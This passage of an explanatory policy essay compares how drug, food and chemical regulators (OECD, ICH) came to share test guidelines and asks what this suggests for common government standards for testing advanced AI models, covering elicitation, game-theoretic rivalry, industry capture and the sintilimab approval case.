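# Common AI testing standards across rival countries: what drug and food regulation show

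## What regulators share when they share a test

Governments rely on tests to decide which products people may buy, and on what terms. A pesticide maker studies its substance in laboratory animals, a drug company runs trials, and a regulator reads the results before allowing the product onto the market. If every country prescribes its own tests, a company that sells in many of them has to repeat much the same study, and regulators can make little use of each other's findings. Regulators have worked on this problem for decades. Medicines regulators and drug companies write common guidelines in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), and the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) sets food standards for the United Nations' food and health agencies.

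Governments have recently begun to test advanced AI models. Several do so jointly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), and some have pledged common technical standards for the work. These governments also want their own AI industries to do well. The regulation of chemicals, drugs and food is worth studying because there, too, states both protect the public and help their exporters. Regulators in those fields often agree on less than the phrase "common standards" suggests.

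### Four layers of agreement

Two regulators can agree on the procedure for testing whether a chemical causes tumours in rats, meaning how many animals the laboratory uses, at what dose and for how long. They can agree on the format of the results, so that readers in both countries interpret a table the same way. They can agree on the threshold, the result at which a regulator allows, restricts or forbids the product. And they can agree on the final decision about a particular chemical, which usually also depends on things that no rat study measures, such as whether farmers have an alternative.

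Regulators can share a test procedure, a reporting format, or a threshold for acceptable results without sharing the other two. Two countries might run the same study and read the same table of results, but one might ban the chemical while the other allows its sale with a warning label. A test guideline is a written procedure for running a test and reporting its result that doesn't specify what result is acceptable. Guidelines are usually easier to agree on than thresholds, because a threshold depends on how much risk the public should bear, and views on that differ between countries.

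However, the design of a test also affects the decisions based on it. Suppose a chemical gives tumours to one rat in a hundred, and a regulator's threshold is "no tumours in the study". With 50 rats, the chance of seeing none is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. With 300 rats it is about 5%. Two regulators with the same threshold but different numbers of rats would often reach different decisions, so a committee that set only the number of animals would also largely determine how strict the threshold was in practice.

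Countries can coordinate testing through three kinds of arrangement, which differ in what they share. Harmonization replaces different national requirements with one agreed text that each regulator applies itself. The text may cover only a test guideline or also set the threshold. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts products or certificates approved by the other. Mutual acceptance of data requires less trust than mutual recognition, because each country accepts the other's test results but remains free to draw its own conclusions from them.

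### The OECD's chemicals decision

The standard example of mutual acceptance of data is a 1981 decision of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies. Its council can adopt decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and non-binding recommendations. The OECD's *Council acts on mutual acceptance of data* describes the 1981 text, which contains both. The text requires each member to accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, rules on how laboratories plan, record and archive their studies. It only recommends that members use those guidelines and principles in their own testing.

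A government may continue to prefer another test at home, but it must not reject a study that followed the common test just because the work was done abroad. The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) limits this duty to non-clinical data on health and environmental safety, which excludes trials in human patients. Under the decision, each government remains free to draw its own conclusions from the data.

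This leaves a problem of trust, since a regulator in Ottawa cannot easily check the work of a laboratory in Milan. A second OECD council act addressed this in 1989. According to a Government of Canada document on laboratory practice, it required members to set up authorities that inspect test facilities and audit individual studies. It also narrowed the 1981 duty, so that members had to accept data only from countries that had set up and funded such authorities. In 1997 the council let countries outside the OECD join on the same terms, and Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa are among those that have.

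The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's chemicals programme, of which mutual acceptance of data is a major part, saves governments and industry a total of more than EUR 309 million a year. That figure appears to be net of costs, since the Food Packaging Forum's summary of the study gives savings of almost EUR 318 million and running costs of EUR 8.8 million. Earlier estimates, adjusted for inflation, were about EUR 90 million in 1998 and EUR 177 million in 2010, but the rise is partly due to the OECD counting a larger part of its work in the 2019 estimate. All three estimates cover the whole programme, so they don't show exactly how much mutual acceptance of data saves, but they are good evidence that it pays for itself many times over.

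### What it means to test an AI model

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they measure only what their writers thought to ask. In expert red-teaming, people with relevant skills, such as virologists or security engineers, spend hours or days trying to get a model to do something dangerous or break its developer's rules. They find problems that benchmarks miss, but a second team might find different ones.

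Both kinds depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Differences in elicitation are the main reason the same model can score differently in two laboratories. If a model solves each exercise in a hacking test on one attempt in five, a laboratory that allows one attempt per exercise will correctly report a score of about 20%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 89%, also correctly, because the chance of ten independent failures is 0.8 to the power of 10, or roughly 11%.

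Other differences are less obvious. One laboratory may let the model run code and search files while the other gives it only a text box. One may count a refusal to answer as a failure, while the other may test a version that the developer has modified not to refuse. If the answers are essays, the laboratories may use different graders. Results also vary by chance, because most models give varying answers to the same question. And while a chemical of a given purity is the same substance in Tokyo and in Paris, a developer can update a model between the two laboratories' tests.

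The same four layers apply to AI. The procedure is the set of tasks plus the methods used to elicit the model's abilities. Two governments that agree on a benchmark by name, but not on the number of attempts, the tools or the model version, have agreed on very little. The format would cover how to report those conditions along with the score. A threshold might be the score at which a developer must add safeguards, and the final decision is whether the model may go on sale.

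### A game between two regulators

Regulators sometimes fail to adopt a common test even though it would save so much, and a simple game shows two of the reasons. Two regulators each choose between test A, which the first already uses, and test B, which the second already uses. Both benefit from sharing a test, but the regulator whose test is chosen gains more because its laboratories and companies do not have to change anything. If the regulators choose different tests, companies duplicate their studies and each regulator gets a payoff of 1. The table lists the first regulator's payoff first.

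| | Second uses A | Second uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First uses A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **First uses B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Either shared test is stable. If both regulators use A, the second would prefer that both use B, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 1, so it stays with A. An agreement therefore needs little policing, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The conflict comes before the agreement, over whose test to use. The political scientist Krasner found the same kind of conflict in global communications, including the allocation of radio spectrum, where states disagreed over which of several efficient deals to strike because each deal favoured different states.

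That fight can leave both regulators worse off than giving way would. If they cannot talk and each picks at random, the game has one further equilibrium, in which each chooses its own test two times in three. They end up with different tests five times in nine, and each averages about 1.67, less than the 2 that the losing side gets from a settled deal. A standing committee is therefore useful simply because it gives regulators a place to agree on a test.

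Now suppose that each regulator also minds how well the other does. Let it subtract from its own payoff w times the rival's, so that w = 0 means indifference to the rival and w = 1 means that a rival's gain hurts as much as one's own gain helps. With both on A, the second regulator's payoff becomes 2 − 3w. If it goes back to B alone, it gets 1 − w. It therefore stays with the shared test only if

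2 − 3w ≥ 1 − w, which means w ≤ 0.5.

The first regulator gets 3 − 2w under the shared test and would stay until w reached 2, so the side with the smaller share leaves first. If both use B, the arithmetic is the same with the roles swapped. For any w between 0.5 and 2, each regulator does better with its own test whatever the other does. At w = 0.6, the second regulator gets 0.2 from sharing A and 0.4 from using its own test, although sharing would still double its plain payoff from 1 to 2.

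Switching costs make agreement harder. If the second regulator must spend c to retrain inspectors and re-equip laboratories, it accepts A only if c + 2w is at most 1. A cost of 0.5 lowers the highest w at which it accepts from 0.5 to 0.25. A package can help if the regulators have two tests to settle and each gives way on one. Each then collects 5 in total, and with no switching costs, both prefer the package to keeping separate tests for any w below 1. But when w is above 0.5, each would do better to keep the half it likes and drop the other, so the package holds only if breaking one half ends both.

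The value 0.5 applies only to these payoffs. A deeper objection is that the game treats w as a fixed trait of a government. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, discusses the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that how much a state cares about a rival's gains follows from its security situation, and so itself needs explaining. On that view, the same two governments could have a w near zero for food colouring and a high one for a model that finds flaws in military software. That seems right, so past cooperation on one product is weak evidence that governments will cooperate on another.

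Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, gives a reason to expect less trouble than the game suggests. Concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two parties, but it matters much less when the underlying problem is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. Agreeing on a common test is not a prisoner's dilemma. The number of competitors depends on the product, and there may not be more than two that matter in a field that two countries dominate.

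### When common standards appear

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist then at Tufts University, tried to predict which international rules would work and which would exist only on paper. His book *All Politics Is Global* (2007), which he summarised in an essay for Cato Unbound the same year, measures a state's regulatory power by the size of its market, because companies will follow the rules of the places where they sell most. By that measure there were two great powers at the time, the United States and the European Union. Drezner called agreement between the great powers both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. The obstacle to agreement is the cost of adjustment (c in the game above), which is highest where the affected people, such as farmers, cannot easily move or change occupation.

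Four outcomes follow, depending on where the great powers and everyone else stand. The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007) summarizes the conditions, and the examples are Drezner's.

| Outcome | Great powers | Other countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonized standards | Agree | Do not strongly object | Technical management of the internet |
| Club standards | Agree | Resist | Financial codes after the crises of the 1990s |
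| Rival standards | Disagree | Line up behind one or the other | Genetically modified crops |
| Sham standards | Disagree | Scatter | Rules on internet content |

In the club case, developing countries' banks faced high costs from strict financial codes, so the United States and the European Union wrote the codes in a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum, where those countries could not delay them. The two powers disagreed about genetically modified crops from the start. Each promoted its own rules in the forums most favorable to it, and neither changed the other's position. Sham standards are texts that governments sign and nobody can enforce. The OECD's chemicals decision fits the club description fairly well, although the club later admitted any country willing to meet its terms.

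The typology may have limited predictive power. Bach (2007), in *Winter 2007 (21.4) Review*, pointed out that it rests on a few cases from two or three decades, all of them still unfolding. Bach also noted that the typology implies each new great power makes agreement less likely. China's market has since grown large enough for the country to count as one.

Another objection is that Drezner says too little about the experts and companies who draft the standards. Büthe and Mattli (2011), in *New Global Rulers*, studied private bodies that write rules for world markets and found that influence depended not on a state's economic power but on whether its own standards organisations passed on information early and presented a single position. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), their summary in The Regulatory Review, describes surveys of more than two thousand firms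 and over two hundred interviews, covering the body that writes international accounting rules and the two that issue 85% of international product standards. American interests tended to win in accounting, where the American system was well organised for the purpose, while European interests tended to win in product standards, where the American system was not well organised.

Two economies of similar size thus got opposite results in different fields, which market size cannot explain. Drezner can reply that great powers hand work to private bodies when it suits them and can take it back, as the same essay argues. The two accounts probably answer different questions. Drezner's better explains whether a common standard will exist and have any effect, while Büthe and Mattli's better explains what it will contain once the great powers have left the details to a committee, and those details make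 up most of a test guideline.

### Industry influence and capture

Such committees have good reason to include companies, which run many of the studies, own much of the data, and know which procedures a laboratory can carry out. Companies also have good reason to join. The worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and toward its own. People make this charge easily, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that they mostly make it on thin evidence.

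In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railroad commission alone, because with age it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter shows only that one interested party predicted this, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission.

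They ask for three things before anyone claims capture. The first is an account of the public interest clear enough for evidence to disprove. The second is a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's. The third is evidence that the industry acted intentionally to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a company gained from a rule or had a motive is not enough. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the same volume, lists innocent reasons why a regulator's choices might match an industry's wishes. One is that the industry and the public sometimes want the same thing, such as a cheaper test that works equally well.

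Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the rule still does more good than having no rule, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing it. Older writers worried mainly about companies that used regulation to keep competitors out. What Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies make a rule less strict or less costly for themselves than would best serve the public, matters more for safety tests.

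In the rat example, a committee that includes company scientists might cut the required number of animals from 300 to 50. This would favour the companies by making their studies cheaper and letting their products pass more often. Anyone calling it capture would have to argue that the public needs a test able to detect a tumour that occurs in one rat in a hundred, and show that the old guideline could do this and the new one cannot. They would also have to produce minutes, drafts or letters in which the companies pushed for the smaller number knowing what it would miss. The charge fails if the records show instead that regulators wanted to spare animals and had a second test to catch what the first would miss, even if the companies welcomed the change.

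Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high bar will miss some real cases. The risk is greater in international committees than in national agencies. The Regulatory Review article notes that private standards bodies have only minimal duties to keep records, which is why Büthe and Mattli had to rely on surveys and interviews. Without records, the intent part of the test is very hard to meet.

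## How drug regulators came to share test guidelines

Drug companies take part openly in ICH. Their trade associations founded it in 1990 with the medicines regulators of the United States, Europe and Japan, because both sides were spending money and staff time on duplicated work. Company scientists still sit in the groups that draft its guidelines.

### Repeated studies in the 1980s

In the 1980s, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in all three regions had to answer much the same questions three times. One question was how long the medicine keeps, which a laboratory tests by storing samples at a fixed temperature and humidity and measuring how quickly they break down. Expectations for these stability studies differed between the regions. ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* describes the studies as the most urgent topic at the start, because companies were running several versions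 for a single product.

The same problem was more serious for animal studies. Regulators had their own rules for testing whether a drug harms fertility or unborn young. The usual cancer test in mice took at least 500 animals and two years, and a drug company might have to repeat it if a second regulator required a different protocol.

Human trials were even harder to share. Japan generally wanted companies to repeat the main trials in Japanese patients, because foreign results might not hold for them. In a talk summarised in *Regulatory science*, Hiroshi Onodera of Japan's medicines agency linked the differences in paperwork and test protocols to "drug lag", the delay before a medicine sold in one country reaches another.

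Regulators had their own reasons to want a change. Mike Ward, who managed international programmes at Health Canada, listed several at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Principles and Definitional Considerations* (2013). Technical requirements were multiplying, agencies had more work, products were more complex, and the public had become less willing to accept risk.

The founding meeting took place in Brussels in April 1990. The six founders were a regulator and a trade association from each region. The regulators were the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission and Japan's health ministry. The World Health Organization (WHO), Canada and a group of smaller European states observed. According to *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018), the drug industry's international federation initially paid for the secretariat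 and housed it in its Geneva head office.

Ward attributed ICH's success to its small number of participants, their similar technical ability, and the regulators' commitment to using what they agreed. He had represented Canada there, so he was not neutral, but his explanation is plausible. The three regions had only three sets of existing rules to reconcile, and each regulator had the staff to judge the others' science. ICH also fits Drezner's description of a club, since the countries that later adopted the guidelines had no part in writing the early ones.

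### One guideline from proposal to use

ICH's guideline E6, on good clinical practice, sets out the duties of everyone involved in a clinical trial, from the doctors who treat the patients to the company that funds it. It includes rules on monitoring, reporting and archiving, so that a regulator can rely on a trial run in another country. The first version dates from 1996. In 2016 ICH added material on electronic records and on concentrating checks where the risks are greatest, but trials had changed enough by then that many people wanted a full revision. *Survey Results and Recommendations from Japanese Stakeholders for Good Clinical Practice Renovation* traces that revision, known as E6(R3), to a 2017 ICH paper and a formal decision at a meeting in Amsterdam in June 2019.

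Any ICH member or observer can propose a topic. A Management Committee ranks the proposals, and the Assembly of all members chooses among them each June. A small group then has about 60 days to write a concept paper on the problem. If ICH wants a business plan on costs and benefits, the group has another 30 days. The drafting then follows five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who signs or adopts | E6(R3) |
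|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A working group drafts a technical document | Lead experts of regulators and companies | From 2019 |
| 2a | Members confirm that there is scientific consensus | Regulators and industry associations | May 2023 |
| 2b | The document becomes a draft guideline | Regulators only | May 2023 |
| 3 | Each region consults the public, and the group revises the draft | Regulators' experts | 2023 to 2024 |
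| 4 | The Assembly adopts the final guideline | Regulators only | January 2025 |
| 5 | Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law | Each regulator for itself | From July 2025 in the EU |

The working groups meet in person for a week twice a year. A rapporteur leads the scientific discussion, and since the 2015 reform a second official, the regulatory chair, has kept the group to its timetable and procedures. In the evenings, the members of each delegation compare notes on their groups. If a group is stuck, senior representatives may approach their counterparts in other delegations before the disagreement becomes entrenched. Ward, in the anniversary publication, gives much of the credit to experts who know when to call a coffee break and who look for ways around another party's domestic legal constraints.

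Companies have most of their influence in the first two steps, when the text takes shape. From step 2b onward, only regulators sign and adopt it. RAPS's *International Harmonization via ICH, WHO, and Other Global Initiatives*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory staff, says this includes the revised draft after consultation. However, a group that has spent years on a document is unlikely to rewrite it at the end. IFPMA, the industry federation that once housed the secretariat, now has no vote in the Assembly, but IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* counts more than 40 of the federation's experts and alternates in over 20 groups.

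Patients and practising doctors contribute to the guidelines mainly through regional consultations. For E6(R3), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop with both groups in June 2020, three years before the first public draft.

The revision was adopted five years and seven months after it became a formal topic. Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines agency, records the adoption in one of its notices titled *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. An annex on newer kinds of trial, such as trials using data from ordinary medical care, followed only in June 2026.

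Other guidelines suggest that this is slow but not unusual. RAPS reported that a related revision, finished in 2021, took four years. The draft of the stability guideline, Q1, came out in April 2025 and the final version on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, so consultation and redrafting alone took 19 months. A change to the cancer tests in rats began in 2012 and was still a draft nine years later, because regulators first wanted to compare predictions with the results of real studies. It is reasonable to expect a major guideline to take four to six years, though these cases are too few to give a reliable average.

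Regulators try to open their public consultations at about the same time, because the working group needs all the comments before it can revise the draft. According to an FDA staff manual, long delays in publishing by any one country postpone the final guideline and can damage trust between the parties.

### A common dossier and an argument about Japanese patients

By mid-2021 ICH had produced 67 guidelines and was working on ten more. Of the 67, 24 covered the quality of medicines, 21 the conduct and reporting of clinical trials, 15 laboratory and animal safety tests, and seven topics spanning these fields. The total shows how much work ICH had done more than how far its members agreed, since one guideline may specify a test in detail while another only sets out principles.

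The best known shared guideline is the Common Technical Document, agreed in 2000, which standardises the format of an application. Companies had previously rearranged the same studies into a different dossier for each regulator. Reviewers in Tokyo and Washington can now find the same rat study in the same place. The document has separate modules for summaries, manufacturing and quality, animal studies, and clinical trials. Another module at the front holds local forms and labels, which still differ by country.

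ICH also maintains a shared medical vocabulary called MedDRA, so that two hospitals reporting the same side effect use the same term. By 2017 more than 6,000 organisations in over 125 countries were using it.

Guideline E5, adopted in 1998, dealt with the harder question of whether trials done abroad could be relied on for Japanese patients. American and European companies suspected that Japan's demand for local trials served partly to protect Japanese drugmakers, but Japanese regulators also had a real scientific concern. Roughly one in five Japanese people, against perhaps one in thirty people of European descent, have a version of a liver enzyme that breaks down certain drugs slowly. Suppose these people end up with four times the usual amount of such a drug in their blood. The average exposure from one dose would then be 1.6 times the usual amount in Japan and 1.1 times in Europe, or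 about 45% higher in Japan. A dose chosen in Europe might therefore be too high for many patients in Japan.

The E5 guideline set out a procedure for deciding when to rely on foreign trials. The regulator first checks whether the trials meet its own standards. It then considers whether the drug is likely to behave differently in its population because of biology, such as genes and body weight, or because of diet and medical practice. If there is little reason to expect a difference, the foreign data may be enough. Otherwise the company runs a bridging study, a smaller local study to test whether the foreign results apply. Such a study might compare blood levels and response at several doses. If the response is similar, the regulator can rely on the large foreign trials without asking for new ones, though the dose may need to change.

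Under E5, Japan kept the right to ask for local evidence and foreign companies got a way to supply much less of it, so neither side had to concede the original point. But E5 sets no numerical threshold for when a drug needs a bridging study or for how similar the results must be. A regulator could therefore still ask for a great deal of local evidence, whether to keep foreign drugs out or because it was cautious in good faith.

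A bridging study also comes after the main trials, so Japanese patients still had to wait for new drugs. In 2007, nearly a decade after E5, they were getting them about two and a half years later than patients in the United States, and the Japanese government set out to close the gap. Regulators increasingly turned to trials that enrol patients in several regions at once under one protocol. In 2017 ICH adopted guideline E17 on planning such trials. Under E17, a company can estimate the drug's effect across all patients and then check whether it looks consistent from region to region.

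### Evidence on time and cost

Most people who have worked in ICH believe that it saved time and money, and the anniversary publication relies largely on their testimony. Its effect is hard to measure because the three founding regions adopted the guidelines at about the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Other things were changing too. The United States began charging companies fees in 1992 to pay for more reviewers, and the EMA opened in 1995. A fall in approval times in the 1990s could have come from the guidelines or from any of these other changes.

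Carolyn Compton, then head of the Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that develops drug-testing standards, told the Institute of Medicine workshop that handling data and preparing for review took up about 40% of regulators' review time. She said that trials using data standards could cut the time needed for analysis and reporting by as much as 60%. These figures suggest that a common format matters more than one might expect. But they are upper estimates from someone whose organisation produced such standards, and they concern data standards in general, so they don't measure what ICH achieved.

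The reduction in animal use is easier to measure. ICH introduced a six-month alternative to the two-year cancer study in at least 500 mice. The alternative uses fewer than half as many mice, which are genetically modified. ICH also cut the longest toxicity studies in animals other than rodents from 12 months to nine. These changes benefit companies and animals, but some researchers have argued that shorter studies protect patients less.

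The review *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* (2026) finds that a guideline on tracking where a gene therapy travels in the body materially reduced country-specific demands in the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada after it took effect in 2023. An older guideline, on showing that a product is still the same after a change in manufacturing, works less well because it was designed around chemical and physical measurements, which capture only part of what a living cell does.

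ICH has put more effort into measuring whether regulators follow the guidelines. After a pilot in 2017, it hired the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science to survey regulators and companies, and further surveys followed in 2019, 2021 and 2024. About 30 companies took part in each of the earlier rounds. The surveys distinguish whether a regulator declares a guideline implemented, whether the regulator's text matches the original, and whether its staff apply the guideline in practice. Asking companies about the last two helps check regulators' own claims.

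The results are mostly favourable. EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* reports that in 2024 companies' views closely matched what authorities had declared. However, the survey's definition of adequate implementation favours companies, because it allows changes to a guideline only if they are justified and do not increase the regulatory burden. A country that added a safety test because it considered the common one too weak could therefore score worse than a country that copied the text. The surveys are good evidence of uniformity, but they don't show whether the guidelines protect patients or how much sooner medicines arrive.

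Even founding members have kept some rules of their own. Wiktorowicz and colleagues, drawing on documents from 1990 to 2017 and 26 interviews, found that requirements had converged for the period before a drug goes on sale, but much less for the period after. The FDA, for example, used a different format for periodic safety reports, and companies that preferred the ICH format had to apply for a waiver. Regulators can also agree on a guideline without having the legal power to carry all of it out at home. Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes* describes how ICH adopted a guideline on changes to approved drugs after critics had objected that it was incompatible with EU law.

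### The 2015 reform

For its first 25 years, ICH was an informal conference with no legal status. Critics said it gave companies too much power. According to Wiktorowicz and colleagues, regulators and industry held equal numbers of votes on its Steering Committee and could vote on a guideline if they failed to reach consensus. Company representatives also chaired some committees until 2012, when ICH restricted that role to regulators. According to ICH's own history, regulators also gained the final say over guidelines that year, so the later reform partly wrote into law what members had already agreed.

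On 23 October 2015 ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law. Its new Assembly replaced the Steering Committee as the main decision-making body. *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), a set of slides by the Assembly's first chair, lists the aims of the reform as a clearer separation between regulators and the companies they regulate, more openness, wider membership and less dependence on industry money. The Assembly still works by consensus, but if it has to vote on a guideline, only regulators take part.

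Funding changed less than voting did. All members now pay fees, and companies no longer house and pay for the secretariat alone. *ICH Transparency* (Brennan, 2017) reports a 2017 budget of about $1.7 million, with fees of about $238,000 for each founding member and $20,000 for each ordinary member. On those figures, the three founding trade associations supplied about $714,000, or 42% of the budget.

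In the same month in 2017, ICH began to publish which members' experts sat in each working group. Outsiders who suspected an industry of skewing a guideline could now find out whose experts had worked on it, but not what those experts had argued. In a statement on the reform released through IFPMA (2015), the members said that the fundamentals of what they wanted to achieve had not changed.

Wider membership changed the balance more. ICH had eight members in 2015, three of them industry associations. By June 2021 it had 18, 12 regulators and six associations, and every member admitted since has been a regulator. Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025, according to RQA's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers* (2025). Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*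 (2026) puts the total in June 2026 at 25 members and 43 observers.

Drafting was still concentrated among fewer members than voting. In May 2021 ICH had 759 experts in 34 working groups, and 58% of them came from eight members: the six founders, Canada and Switzerland. A new member can vote against a guideline, but writing one requires specialists with time to spare.

New regulators must accept the existing guidelines in stages. Before joining, an applicant must attend at least three meetings in two years, send experts to working groups, and implement the guidelines on stability testing, good manufacturing practice for active ingredients, and good clinical practice. After joining, it submits a plan to implement five more within five years, covering the Common Technical Document, the medical vocabulary, and side-effect reporting. It should implement the rest as soon as possible.

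ICH has limited power to enforce this duty. It cannot fine regulators or overrule their decisions, but it can refuse membership, publish survey results, and consider implementation when members stand for election to the Management Committee. Even so, the staged approach ensures that a newcomer has used some of the common rules before it helps write others.

Buyers of medicines, especially in poorer countries, had used ICH membership as a sign that an agency was strict, and admitting more regulators made that sign less reliable. As the membership grew, WHO proposed to change its definition of "stringent regulatory authorities", which it had tied directly to ICH, according to Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*. An outsider can check fairly easily whether an agency has implemented a set of guidelines, but can't so easily check the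 quality of its judgement.

### China's entry

China's medicines regulator joined in June 2017. The country already had one of the world's largest drug markets, but its approval system was working poorly. In 2015, about 22,000 applications were waiting for review. In July of that year, the regulator ordered companies to check the trial data behind more than 1,600 of them and warned of penalties for fabrication. The companies withdrew most of those applications.

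The government then hired many more reviewers and let companies start a clinical trial if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days. In October 2017 it dropped a rule that had kept most foreign drugs out of Chinese trials until they reached a later stage of testing abroad. In 2018 it published conditions for accepting foreign trial data. They included an analysis, similar to one E5 recommends, of whether the drug worked differently in Chinese patients.

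ICH membership suited these plans. It gave Chinese officials a ready-made set of rules that foreign companies already followed, and reformers could point to it as an outside commitment when others resisted. Chinese companies could hope to use one set of studies at home and abroad, while foreign companies got a quicker route into a very large market. China also gained a share in writing later guidelines. RAPS's *ICH Advances Guidance, Adds New Members* reports that the Assembly voted China's regulator onto the Management Committee in June 2018, a year after it joined.

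Implementation began quickly. In January 2018 the regulator announced dates for all five priority guidelines. The Common Technical Document came first, in February, for several classes of new drug. The last deadline, for electronic reports of side effects from drugs already on sale, fell in July 2022, near the end of the five years that ICH allows. According to Swissmedic, members elected China to another three-year term on the Management Committee in 2024, and ICH used that year's survey to decide which regulators could stand. China must therefore have met the standard for implementation, though this doesn't prove that Chinese reviewers apply every guideline as their American counterparts would.

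China accepted more than 60 ICH guidelines that it had played almost no part in writing. This went more smoothly than Bach's reading of Drezner would suggest, since on that reading each new great power makes agreement less likely. One reason is that the guidelines already existed, so countries did not have to fight over whose test to use, and China could either join a large system or stay outside it. Another is that Chinese companies had few original medicines to sell in the United States in 2017, so American firms stood to gain customers from China's entry and had little to fear from new competitors. Because China was a political rival but not yet much of a commercial rival in new drugs, ICH's record from 2017 is weaker evidence about fields in which the two countries already compete closely.

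### Sintilimab and the limits of a shared guideline

The commercial rivalry began within five years. Sintilimab is an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Innovent Biologics, a company in Suzhou, developed it with the American drugmaker Eli Lilly. In 2021 the partners sought US approval to sell it, with chemotherapy, as a first treatment for a common type of lung cancer. Their main evidence was a trial called ORIENT-11, which randomly assigned 397 patients, all in China, to chemotherapy with either sintilimab or a placebo. The median time before the cancer worsened was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months without it.

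On 10 February 2022 the FDA asked its panel of outside cancer advisers whether the companies should have to run more trials to show that the result applied to American patients and medical care before the agency decided whether to approve sintilimab. The panel voted 14 to 1 that they should. The next month the FDA declined to approve the drug and asked for a trial, run in several countries, that compared it with the treatment American patients were already getting and measured how long patients lived.

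The FDA had other concerns besides ancestry. American doctors already had a similar antibody, pembrolizumab, made by the US company Merck. It had been shown to lengthen life when added to chemotherapy. ORIENT-11 had compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone, so there was no direct evidence that sintilimab worked as well as pembrolizumab. The trial's main measure was the time until the cancer grew, not survival, and the companies had designed the trial without consulting the FDA.

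In Lilly's favour, antibodies of this type had worked about equally well in Asian and Western patients in other trials, so there was little biological reason to expect a difference. The company also promised a price about 40% below its competitors'. In 2019 Richard Pazdur, head of the FDA's cancer centre, had publicly welcomed the idea that Chinese drugs might lower prices, so Lilly could reasonably feel that the agency had changed its mind after the trial was over.

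No ICH guideline settled the matter. E5 allows a regulator to accept foreign data but doesn't require it to. The FDA could also cite E17, which favours trials in several regions and which ICH adopted while China was a member. US regulations permit approval on foreign data alone, but only if the data apply to the American population and to American medical practice. A common test guideline helps least with the second condition, because what a new drug has to beat depends on the treatments patients in each country already have.

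The FDA was probably not simply refusing Chinese evidence, because it later approved toripalimab, another antibody of the same type from a Chinese company. The approval, in October 2023, was for a cancer of the upper throat, and the main trial had enrolled patients only in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore. That cancer is rare in the United States, and the FDA had not approved any drug specifically for it, so the objection about existing treatments did not apply.

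Medical reasons explain the contrast better than a wish to shield American companies does. Both fit it, since Merck had a large lung cancer business to lose and no comparable product approved for the throat cancer. But the flaw in the comparison with chemotherapy would also have counted against a trial run in the United States, and one of the two companies that the FDA turned down was American.

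## Whether drug companies weakened the shared safety tests

When regulators replace several national tests with one, they also decide how demanding the common test will be. John Abraham, a sociologist at the University of Sussex, and Tim Reed studied the animal tests that ICH agreed in the 1990s and concluded that its members had settled on less testing than patients needed. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, they accused regulators and large drug companies of using talk of scientific progress to justify the "lowering and loosening" of standards. In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), which dealt with cancer tests, they argued that ICH was speeding up drug development at the expense of safety.

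The charge is that the tests became weaker and that drug companies were responsible. Two ICH guidelines allow a fairly close look at both claims. S1 covers cancer studies in rats and mice, and S4 covers how long companies must dose animals in general toxicity studies.

### The 1997 compromise on mice

A drug may take decades to cause cancer, far longer than a clinical trial lasts. From the early 1970s, regulators therefore expected companies to give any drug meant for long-term use to rats and mice for about two years, most of the animals' lives, and count the tumours. Cheaper tests on cells and microbes can identify drugs that damage DNA, but they miss drugs that cause cancer in other ways, such as by disturbing hormones. The two-year studies were the main screen for those drugs. Monro and MacDonald (1998), in *Evaluation of the carcinogenic potential of pharmaceuticals*, estimated that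 studying both species used more than 1,200 animals and took at least three years, including planning and analysis.

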